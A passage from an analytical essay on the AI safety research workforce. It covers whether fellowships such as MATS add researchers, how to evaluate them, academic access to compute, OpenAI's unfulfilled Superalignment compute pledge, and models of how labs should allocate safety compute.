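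The table leaves out what the runner-up does after being turned down. If the lab's runner-up would go to METR and do work worth 4, the first-column total for joining the lab rises from 12 to 16, and the lab becomes the better choice. If the runner-up would join the pretraining team instead, the case for the institute gets stronger. Researchers usually can't observe any of this, but an employer knows who came second and could tell a candidate roughly how close the decision was.

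If anyone who took a lab safety post would speed up capabilities by the same amount, a researcher wouldn't prevent that harm by turning the post down. This spillover matters to her decision only if the lab would otherwise leave the post empty or if she is more likely than the runner-up to cause it. A donor or regulator deciding whether such posts should exist at all would have to count all of it.

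The same reasoning weakens Bengio's appeal when one researcher considers it alone, since the lab can replace her. The appeal works better if many people act together, because the lab would run out of good replacements, but the result then depends heavily on who leaves. Losing half of its capabilities researchers would probably slow a lab's progress. If half of its safety researchers left instead, the lab could continue at nearly the same speed with fewer people looking for problems.

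## Do fellowships add safety researchers?

A research fellowship pays someone to spend a few months on a safety project under an experienced researcher. Fellowships have become the usual way into safety research for people whom labs and nonprofits wouldn't hire yet. They add to the number of safety researchers only if some fellows would not otherwise have gone into safety research, and if there are jobs for them afterwards.

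### From application to job

The largest and best-known fellowship is MATS, a nonprofit programme in Berkeley and London. Fellows work full-time for 12 weeks, and some stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS pays them $1,250 a week, gives them $2,000 of compute a week and helps with housing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Over 12 weeks, the stipend and compute alone come to $39,000 per fellow.

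About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, according to MATS's (2026) analysis of the programme's selection data. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and scored the rest on research skill, technical ability and softer skills. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. About 120 people, or roughly one in 18 of the original applicants, got offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list.

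What a fellow works on depends largely on their choice of mentor. Arthur Conmy, who supervises interpretability projects, meets his fellows as a group for an hour a week and helps them with obstacles in between, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. He looks for people who can run experiments quickly, since he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. Fellows usually hope to finish with a paper and a good reference to show employers.

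Applying also takes a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application. In summer 2026, 600 people reached the last stage, and four in five of them got no offer. If each of the 600 spent 22 hours applying, they spent 13,200 hours in total, or more than six years of full-time work.

Other programmes vary in length and pay, as cleverhack's list shows:

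| Programme | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total |
| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| MATS Residency, for independent researchers | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year |

Some labs run their own fellowships. Anthropic first offered 10 to 15 technical professionals six months of full-time safety research with funding and a mentor, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. According to an estimate that cleverhack cites, the programme later drew more than 2,000 applications and accepted about 1.6 percent, which would be a little over 30 people.

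MATS finds mentors at many organizations, whereas a lab that runs its own fellowship chooses the research and can watch possible recruits work for six months. This benefits the lab even if the programme adds nobody to the field. If Anthropic hires a fellow for an alignment post it would have filled anyway, it may get a better researcher, but the number of posts stays the same.

### More graduates than jobs

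In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships this year. That is more than the 600 to 1,200 people thought to do technical safety research full-time. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

Such low rates make getting into at least one fellowship look harder than it is, because people apply to several. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme takes 40 of them. Each programme accepts 4 percent of applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 20 percent of them become fellows. Part-time remote programmes also accept a larger share of their applicants, closer to 20 percent, according to the estimate cleverhack cites.

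MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 percent founded safety organizations. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, also suggests a figure of about 80 percent. Both Clay and Żurek are cautious about that number, and Żurek suspects that short or remote programmes do worse.

If "working on AI safety" means a full-time research job, the 80 percent figure can't hold for this year's graduates, because it would imply 1,600 to 2,000 new safety researchers in a single year. At the growth rate estimated in 2025, the field would add about 130 full-time researchers a year, and even if that estimate is much too low, there won't be nearly enough jobs. Some graduates will return to their degrees, and others will do a second fellowship or take policy jobs. But many of those who want a research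 job probably won't find one soon.

### Where alumni work

A survey that MATS sent out in the third quarter of 2025 got 123 replies. Of the 106 alumni in the analysis, about 95 percent count as working for an AI safety organization and about 81 percent as working for a frontier lab. Most must be in both categories, which the analysis doesn't define. Its written summary gives a lower figure for safety organizations, 50 to over 80 percent. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

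The survey also doesn't show how many alumni do capabilities research. Someone on a lab's pretraining team and someone on its alignment team would both count as working for a frontier lab. This is a serious gap because the skills fellows learn by running experiments on language models are useful to both teams. If a fellowship led a physicist to do safety research for a year and then pretraining research for ten, it would have done more for capabilities than for safety.

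The survey is more informative about how alumni think MATS helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills were the most common answer, but the other three mostly help people get hired. A stronger résumé can get a fellow a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, while better skills make her more useful wherever she works.

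### Training or selection?

A programme that admits 120 of 2,200 applicants should expect them to do well whatever it teaches them. When alumni succeed because of whom the programme admitted, economists call it a selection effect. To measure the training's effect, evaluators have to estimate how the same people would have done without it.

Hardly anyone has tried to measure whether fellowships add safety researchers. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters puts total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more.

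MATS has published more evidence on this than most fellowships. In a 2024 survey, 78 percent of alumni with a publication said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS also reports that 10 percent thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. But the 78 percent includes people who said only "possibly", fewer than half of the alumni answered, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Thomas-Walters notes that in MATS's reports, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into safety research.

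The cost of adding a safety researcher through a fellowship depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a fellowship spends $50,000 on each of 100 fellows, or $5 million in all, and 80 of them go into safety research. The cost per entrant is $62,500. If 60 of the 80 would have gone into safety anyway, the fellowship has added only 20 researchers, at $250,000 each. In the table, the number of entrants stays at 80 and only the number who would have entered anyway changes.

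| Would have entered anyway | Added by the fellowship | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $125,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $1 million |

The programme would report the same 80 percent success in every row.

The count of 20 added researchers may also be too high. If half of them took jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good candidates, who then left the field, the fellowship added only ten researchers, at $500,000 each. That figure covers only the cost of bringing people into the field, and employers still have to pay their salaries every year.

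On the other hand, the example leaves out the value of starting sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Thomas-Walters that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have entered. If the 60 each started six months sooner, they would supply 30 extra years of research. The 20 added researchers would supply 100 years if each stayed for five. Counting both lowers the cost of an extra year of research from $50,000 to about $38,000. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would give the early months more weight.

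Fellowships can also have large effects through a few people. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If he is right, that one case could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, because an organization creates new jobs. But MATS chose which testimonials to quote, and a determined founder may underestimate his chances of succeeding without help.

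### Evidence from other sciences

Older sciences have better evidence because their funding agencies kept records of the people they rejected. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded graduate fellowships since 1952. Chapman and McCauley (1993) compared winners with unsuccessful applicants whom the judges had rated about equally. The winners were more likely to finish their doctorates, but they did not clearly do better on early career measures such as faculty posts and research grants. This suggests that much of NSF fellows' later success comes from selection rather than from the fellowship itself.

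Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2005), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, studied changes in the value of the NSF stipend over half a century. When it rose relative to what graduates could earn elsewhere, more people applied and the winners had better academic records. The stipend therefore affects who applies, but raising it may not produce more scientists, because the extra applicants may have been going to graduate school anyway. MATS reports that it cut its own stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24, but one cut in a fast-growing programme is weak evidence of how applicants respond to pay.

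Training may matter more after the doctorate. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health. A fellowship led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20 percent.

The closest parallel to a career-changing fellowship is an NIH programme that taught research to young doctors during the Vietnam War. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) followed 3,075 applicants from 1965 to 1975 and compared participants with similar doctors who passed the first screening but weren't selected. Participants were twice as likely to choose a research-focused job.

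That is a large effect, but safety fellowships may not match it. The NIH training lasted years, not 12 weeks. It also counted as military service, so it attracted doctors who mainly wanted to avoid the war, and some of them presumably discovered that they liked research. Most MATS applicants are already interested in AI safety, so the programme has fewer people to persuade. The study also couldn't compare people on either side of a strict cut-off, so the NIH may have favoured doctors who were keener on research than the records show.

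Winning a grant or fellowship can help someone's career even if it teaches her nothing. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found that Dutch scientists who narrowly won an early grant received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost. Some of the losers had stopped applying. But a study of more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes found that near-miss applicants' research was often cited more than that of people who won at the first attempt, according to Times Higher Education's *Help 'near miss' researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025). Failure may have made the near-miss applicants try harder, or the less able may have given up, leaving a stronger group.

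The Dutch result is a reason not to assume that safety fellows succeed later because of their training. Employers who see MATS on a résumé as a sign of quality will hire more of its alumni, even if the rejected applicants were just as good.

### How to find out

Thomas-Walters proposes the same kind of comparison for safety fellowships. Programmes already have application scores for the people they narrowly rejected, and a researcher could look up where those people and the fellows were working 18 months later. Programmes would not have to change how they select fellows, but they would need a legal basis for using old applications, such as the applicants' consent.

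The method depends on people near the admission cutoff being similar, and there is good evidence that they are. Across three MATS rounds, information from the applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the differences in how mentors later rated fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not who did well. Part of the reason is that mentors rate only the people MATS admits. If nearly all of them are good programmers, the test can't distinguish between them, though it might still distinguish them from the rest of the 2,200 applicants. So the results suggest that the 120th choice and the 121st differ very little, but they don't show that selection is random.

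In the summer 2026 round of MATS, roughly the top 600 applicants could apply to mentors, but mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers among them. Comparing the 590th applicant with the 610th would therefore compare two people who both missed out on a fellowship. It would be better to compare the 63 people on the waiting list with the fellows whom mentors ranked lowest.

One fellowship round would be too small to give a precise estimate. If each group had 60 people, and 80 percent of the fellows worked in safety jobs compared with 60 percent of the comparison group, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Five rounds, with 300 people in each group, would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Smaller programmes would have to pool their results.

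Rejected applicants also keep applying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Many will have tried other programmes too. If a third of the comparison group joined an equally effective fellowship, a true effect of 20 points would be measured as about 13. An evaluator would need to record who joined other fellowships and interpret the result as the effect of adding one more place, not of fellowships in general.

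A lottery would give a cleaner answer than a cut-off. Kidd objects that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that a weaker cohort would waste their time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The first two objections are much weaker if the lottery is small. A mentor with two places could fill one with her first choice and name three people she would be equally happy to have in the other. MATS would then draw one of the three at random. Across 100 mentors, that would produce 100 winners and 200 comparable losers in a single round.

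The delay matters less if MATS expects to be running in two years, and a study of past applicants could start now. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker with 584 entries on former fellows' papers and citations, so the programme would mainly need to add data on the applicants it turned down. Whoever does the study should define success before looking at the data. They should also record which team alumni join at a lab, so that a capabilities job doesn't count as a success.

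Either design measures the effect on people who nearly missed out. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, objected that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a cut-off study would never include those three. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side offered data. But a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places needs to know the effect on the people who would fill them, and those people are near the cut-off.

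### Who will supervise them?

More fellowship places would help less than they used to if organizations can't employ many of the graduates. At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many technical organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so even those with money could take on only a few junior staff. They preferred people who could already work independently.

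Suppose, for illustration, that 200 senior researchers can each supervise two juniors, so the field has room for 400 juniors. Each year 40 juniors become senior. They vacate 40 places and can supervise 80 more people, which creates 120 openings whether fellowships produce 500 graduates or 2,500. With 2,500, employers can be choosier, but they hire no more people. If 60 juniors became senior each year instead of 40, there would be 180 openings, three more for each additional junior who became a supervisor.

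Mentors for the fellowships seem easier to find. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 and 40 for about 90 the next summer, according to *Satvik Golechha*, MATS's profile of a former fellow. By summer 2026 it had about 100 for 120. Mentoring a fellow takes an hour or two a week for three months, a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Kidd still considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, so the best mentors may be scarce despite the rise in numbers.

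Scarce supervision also makes fellowships more useful to employers. Teichman found that managers rely most on a recommendation from a safety researcher they trust, because a bad hire would be too damaging, and that they learn little from professors who call every student brilliant. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months can give that recommendation, so even a fellowship that taught nothing could save employers time and improve their choices. Some of his interviewees favor four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce little research.

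Żurek concludes that new programmes would still be valuable if they drew on more senior people or trained for jobs that employers struggle to fill. Research managers are especially scarce, and they don't need to be outstanding researchers. The MATS Residency moves in this direction by paying up to 30 people a year to pursue their own long-term research. Demand for senior people is also likely to grow as AI tools take over more junior work. Our doctoral student already has an offer from METR, so a 12-week fellowship would delay her. But METR could hire more people like her if it had more people able to manage them.

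### What fellows learn to work on

Mentors set most of the topics, so whoever chooses the mentors has a lot of influence over what new safety researchers study. In one selection round, MATS asked advisers to rate mentor candidates out of ten. It generally accepted those rated 7 or higher, and took some rated 5 to 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it worried that its advisers shared the same biases.

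For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and sorted them by theme. Garg regards each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. The projects vary widely. SPAR, a part-time programme, listed 137 for spring 2026, including one on detecting deception from a model's internal activity and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. At MATS, interpretability, tests of dangerous capabilities, and control and oversight are all large enough for its analysts to compare what mentors in each area look for.

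Fellowships can also teach students about subjects they might not encounter at their universities, a benefit that a headcount doesn't measure. AI control hardly appears at the main machine-learning conferences, so a student in an ordinary computer science department may never meet anyone who works on it. A fellowship can introduce her to the subject in three months. The effect may last, since the doctors who trained at the NIH kept the style of research they learned there for the rest of their careers.

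If a fellowship favours the wrong research topics, the effects could last for years. When mentors prefer topics that suit a 12-week project and a quick paper, fellows may learn to avoid questions that take longer to answer. Interpretability and capability tests can also help developers make models more capable, so the choice of topics affects how much of the added work is purely safety research.

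Some shortages are in particular kinds of job rather than research topics. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for* argues that almost all entry programmes train researchers, despite broad agreement that research isn't the most neglected career in the field. Żurek notes that nearly half of the AI lab positions on one job board for people who want to do good asked for information security skills, which very few programmes teach. A programme that trained 50 people to protect labs' models from theft might fill more empty posts than one that trained another 50 junior researchers.

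## Does access to compute change what researchers study?

MATS spends more on each fellow's compute than on the fellow's stipend. Most experiments on language models need a lot of computation, so limited access to compute can restrict the questions researchers study in their present jobs and give them a reason to move to an employer that has more.

### Which safety questions need a frontier lab?

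Researchers may need access to models as well as chips. They need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to examine or retrain it, and they may need access before release to study the newest systems. Anyone with money can rent chips, but only the developer can share an unreleased model or weights it has kept private.

| Kind of safety research | What it needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
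| Theory | Hardly any compute | Anyone |
| New interpretability methods | A few chips and a small model with public weights | Universities and nonprofits |
| Tests of how a released model behaves | Money to pay for queries | Universities and nonprofits |
| Checking that a method works on the strongest models | Usually private weights | Labs, and outsiders they admit |
| Changing how a large model is first trained | Thousands of chips for weeks | Labs |

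Academics can pay to query a commercial model such as GPT-4, but they can't get the model itself. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, notes that this limits the research they can do. For example, a student can measure how often such a model gives a false answer but can't look inside it for the cause.

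A project can also need a lab for only one step. In December 2023, OpenAI researchers tested whether a weak model could supervise a much stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Outsiders could repeat the experiment with two small public models, but only OpenAI could run it on GPT-4.

Anthropic (2026) holds that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. The company benefits if researchers believe this, since it is one of the few places that can offer such contact. The claim is most convincing for research on behaviour that appears only in the strongest models, such as skilful deception, and least convincing for work on new methods that researchers can try on small models first.

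### How far behind are universities?

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from universities. The compute used to train such models has been doubling about every five months. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget to rent more.

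Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used data-centre GPU, at the end of 2025. If 2,000 people shared half of them for research, each person would have about 425, a hundred times as many as the typical academic has. Managers decide which experiments get the most chips, so a new recruit couldn't use her 425 as she liked. But she could run some experiments in an afternoon that would take weeks at a university.

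The survey figures seem to come from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed only 50 researchers at 35 institutions, so they are rough. The paper's findings on what academics can do with their chips were more encouraging. It calculated how long typical university hardware would take to train Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion parameters. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. With better settings, four GPUs could do it in 18 days. That is enough to study how training shapes a small model, but GPT-3 was already 175 times as large in 2020.

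Access to compute is also unequal among universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

Epoch AI estimates that the biggest frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That leaves many chips for others, but universities mostly lack the money to rent them. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, running eight H100s all year would cost about $175,000, more than twice the salary of a typical American postdoctoral researcher.

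### Do researchers choose different topics?

There is better evidence that compute changes who publishes than that it changes what they study. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated the unexpected success of deep learning in 2012 as a sudden increase in the value of compute, and estimated what would have happened without it. Large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities came to publish more at the main AI conferences, while lower-ranked universities lost ground.

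Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that teams made up only of academics had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on the large models that others adapt for their own uses. Academics had turned to studying and adapting models that companies had already trained. This shift came as the compute gap between academia and industry widened, but the labs were also hiring many academics who worked on large models, which would have produced part of this pattern.

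A shortage of compute may even help safety research. A professor who can't compete with OpenAI at building models has more reason to study how existing ones work or fail. The conference papers fit this explanation, since their largest safety topic is interpretability, which needs only a few chips. But AI control hardly appears at those conferences, even though much of that work also needs little compute. Supervisors' knowledge and reviewers' familiarity with a topic probably influence what researchers study at least as much as access to compute does.

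Citation studies don't settle whether access to compute changes what researchers study. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading language processing conferences and concludes that more GPUs don't guarantee more influence. It also cites Hao and colleagues (2025), who found that papers using more GPU resources tended to have more citations. Well-equipped groups often have better-known members too, so this correlation can't show how much the GPUs contributed. Neither result can show which projects researchers gave up because they lacked GPUs.

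There is even less evidence on how strongly compute draws researchers to the labs, because its effect is hard to separate from the effect of pay.

### Grants of compute and model access

Governments and labs have tried to narrow the gap in access to compute. In January 2024, the NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing and data. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years, but the pilot was much smaller and relied partly on donations from companies. Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research with money and compute.

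| Programme | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Company gifts included $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft, in computing and software | 35 projects in the first round, on many subjects |
| Alignment Project | £15 million at launch and £27 million by February 2026 | 60 projects in the first round |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million in total | Academics, nonprofits and graduate students |
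| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of credits each | Researchers studying the safe use of AI |

The NAIRR serves AI research in general. If researchers divided its compute in the same proportions as their conference papers, about a twelfth would go to safety, or some $4 million of the $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft. The rest would support medicine, materials science and a good deal of capabilities research. Programmes reserved for safety, like the Alignment Project, are therefore much more likely to change the split between safety and capabilities. But a general programme might help indirectly by keeping people in universities who would otherwise have joined a lab's pretraining team.

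None of these programmes appears to have published a comparison between the researchers it supported and similar applicants it rejected. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that public efforts would make compute more available but were unlikely to narrow the divide in AI research much, and it found little evidence on which solutions would work. Awarding some grants through a small lottery, as could be done to test fellowships, would show whether a grant changes what recipients study and where they work.

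A lab chooses who gets its credits and can stop providing them, so a researcher who depends on them may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the lab. The credits also usually cover only queries to the lab's models, not access to the weights.

Researchers need more than hardware to build a research programme. In 2024, the University of Memphis set up iTiger, the first shared GPU cluster of its size in a region where many colleges had little access to GPUs. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) reports that the team also offered seed funding to get more researchers to use the cluster.

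### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team that would try, within four years, to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over those four years.

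The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast amount of compute. To make sure the system was trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, search automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI meant the compute to attract researchers as well as support their work, and it urged successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch".

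The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It was also vague. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever said whether it meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent in each year, or very little until the fourth. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the three readings would have given the team these shares of the company's current compute:

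| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. Managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published the experiment with GPT-4, but one of the six said that the shortage had delayed its more ambitious ideas.

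Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to keep working on alignment. Fortune later listed other safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, who had both worked on the GPT-4 experiment.

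Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions about the compute. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented losing their team, but their account agrees with Leike's public one. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

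OpenAI could argue that it hadn't strictly broken its promise. In the announcement, it pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. A share of 1 or 2 percent in the first year would also fit the third reading. But OpenAI never published an account showing that other teams had used the rest. Because there was no agreed way to count the compute, the team depended on a powerful leader to ask for it.

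### Anthropic's 6 percent

Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports. Anthropic published the figure in September 2026, and frontier labs rarely release such data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measurement as a way to show the public which work gets the resources. Compute is useful for this because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a company statement quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

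Anthropic considers the 6 percent conservative. It leaves out the compute for classifiers that look for misuse, as well as work that improves both safety and capabilities, which Dean and Larsen would also count as capabilities work in an audit. Anthropic says safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its overall safety effort, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

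Data from a single week can also be misleading. If Anthropic started a training run that doubled the compute used by the rest of its research, safety's share would fall from 6 to about 3 percent, even though safety experiments would be using as much compute as before. The method is still a prototype, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check such figures.

The 6 percent isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the company's compute. If research and development takes 70 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety research gets about 4 percent of the total. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for a much larger share, with at least a third of AI research and development budgets going to safety and ethical use.

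### Where would more safety compute come from?

Unless a lab has idle chips, more compute for safety research means less for capabilities research or for customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether that compute should come from capabilities research or from customers. In the paper's example, capabilities research starts with 50 percent of the compute, safety research with 5 percent and customers with 45 percent, and the lab takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms the best human experts.

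Taking compute from customers worsens their service during the 18 months but doesn't change the pace of capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research slows the lab down, so safety knowledge has more time to build up before each more dangerous model arrives. But the lab then spends longer with each model while it is still risky, and customers wait longer for the finished one.

Slowing capabilities research takes a large cut in its compute. In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so halving the share that goes to capabilities research slows it by only 29 percent. Growth in the lab's total compute offsets part of that slowdown, so the lab finishes this research after 22.1 months instead of 18.

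The safety side has diminishing returns too. If s is safety's share of compute and it starts at 5 percent, the speed of learning relative to the start is

½ + ½√(s/5%)

The first half is what the lab learns without any dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan compares the two sources after compute taken from customers has already raised safety's share to 14.8 percent. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety. The total hazard is again the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, and customers' loss is given as a share of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months.

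| Source of the extra point | Cut in total hazard | Cost to customers | Cut per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3 points | 1.3% | 2.6 points |
| Capabilities research, if its chips can serve customers afterwards | 4.1 points | 2.1% | 1.9 points |
| Capabilities research, if they can't | 4.1 points | 1.2% | 3.5 points |

In this comparison, taking a percentage point of compute from capabilities research always reduces the hazard more than taking it from customers. Whether it also sacrifices less value depends on how the capabilities team's chips can be used after the lab finishes. If they can all serve customers immediately, delaying the finish loses a lot of value, so taking compute from customers sacrifices less. If the chips are unsuitable for customers, delay loses little, and taking compute from capabilities research sacrifices less. The two sources are equally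 good when customers would get 63.5 percent of the compute after the lab finishes.

Capabilities research is also the cheaper source of extra safety compute, whatever happens to the chips, if it starts with more than about 64 percent of the compute. Losing one percentage point then removes a smaller fraction of its share, so the delay costs less. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That suggests extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

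If safety work gets 14.8 percent of compute throughout, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early makes every later AI system safer. Customers are no worse off than with the constant share.

These risk figures follow from assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. Gan assumed both the 75 percent and the productivity of safety research, setting the latter so that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance to 40 percent. If the chance at full speed were 25 percent, the same early spending would lower it to 14 percent. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as assumed, slowing capabilities research would cut the hazard less than taking compute from customers would. The choice of where to take compute from also depends on how much customers value additional services,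 which Gan assumes rather than measures.

### Are chips or people scarcer?

Gan's model leaves out researchers and assumes that safety knowledge grows with compute, as if a lab always had enough people to use it. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a safety team should ask for more chips or more staff. A team is short of compute if its experiments wait in a queue, and short of people if it has good ideas that nobody has time to try.

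The Superalignment team had about 25 people and strong leaders, but it lacked the compute to run some of its projects. There is no public report of a similar shortage at Anthropic. Anthropic's safety research gets about 6 percent of its research compute, and safety researchers generally make up between a few percent and a tenth of research staff at the frontier labs. If Anthropic's share of safety researchers is in that range, they may each have about as much compute as their colleagues, or somewhat less. That wouldn't prove they have enough, but it doesn't suggest a severe shortage.

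Outside the labs, a shortage of people usually limits research more than a shortage of compute. Fellowships already produce far more graduates than employers can supervise, and more GPUs wouldn't add experienced supervisors. Much interpretability and theory work can be done with the chips that universities have. The exceptions are projects that need large training runs or private model weights. Researchers who need private weights must have the developer's permission, however much compute they have.

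This could change as AI agents do more of the research, and a small team with plenty of compute could then do work that once required a large one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents in one Anthropic experiment used about $18,000 of compute to close 97 percent of a performance gap on a safety problem, while two people closed 23 percent in a week.

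Moving compute can also move people. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a lab that cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. Most of the difference goes to customers, but non-capabilities research rises from 4 to 11 percent. With less than a third of their former share, some capabilities researchers would probably rather join a safety team whose share had nearly tripled than wait for chips. The IFP plan for risky automated research also covers both talent and compute. Many of the researchers who switched would already know how to run large experiments, so they would need less training than new graduates, but someone would still have to show them which safety problems are worth the compute.

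## Can academic incentives move researchers into safety?

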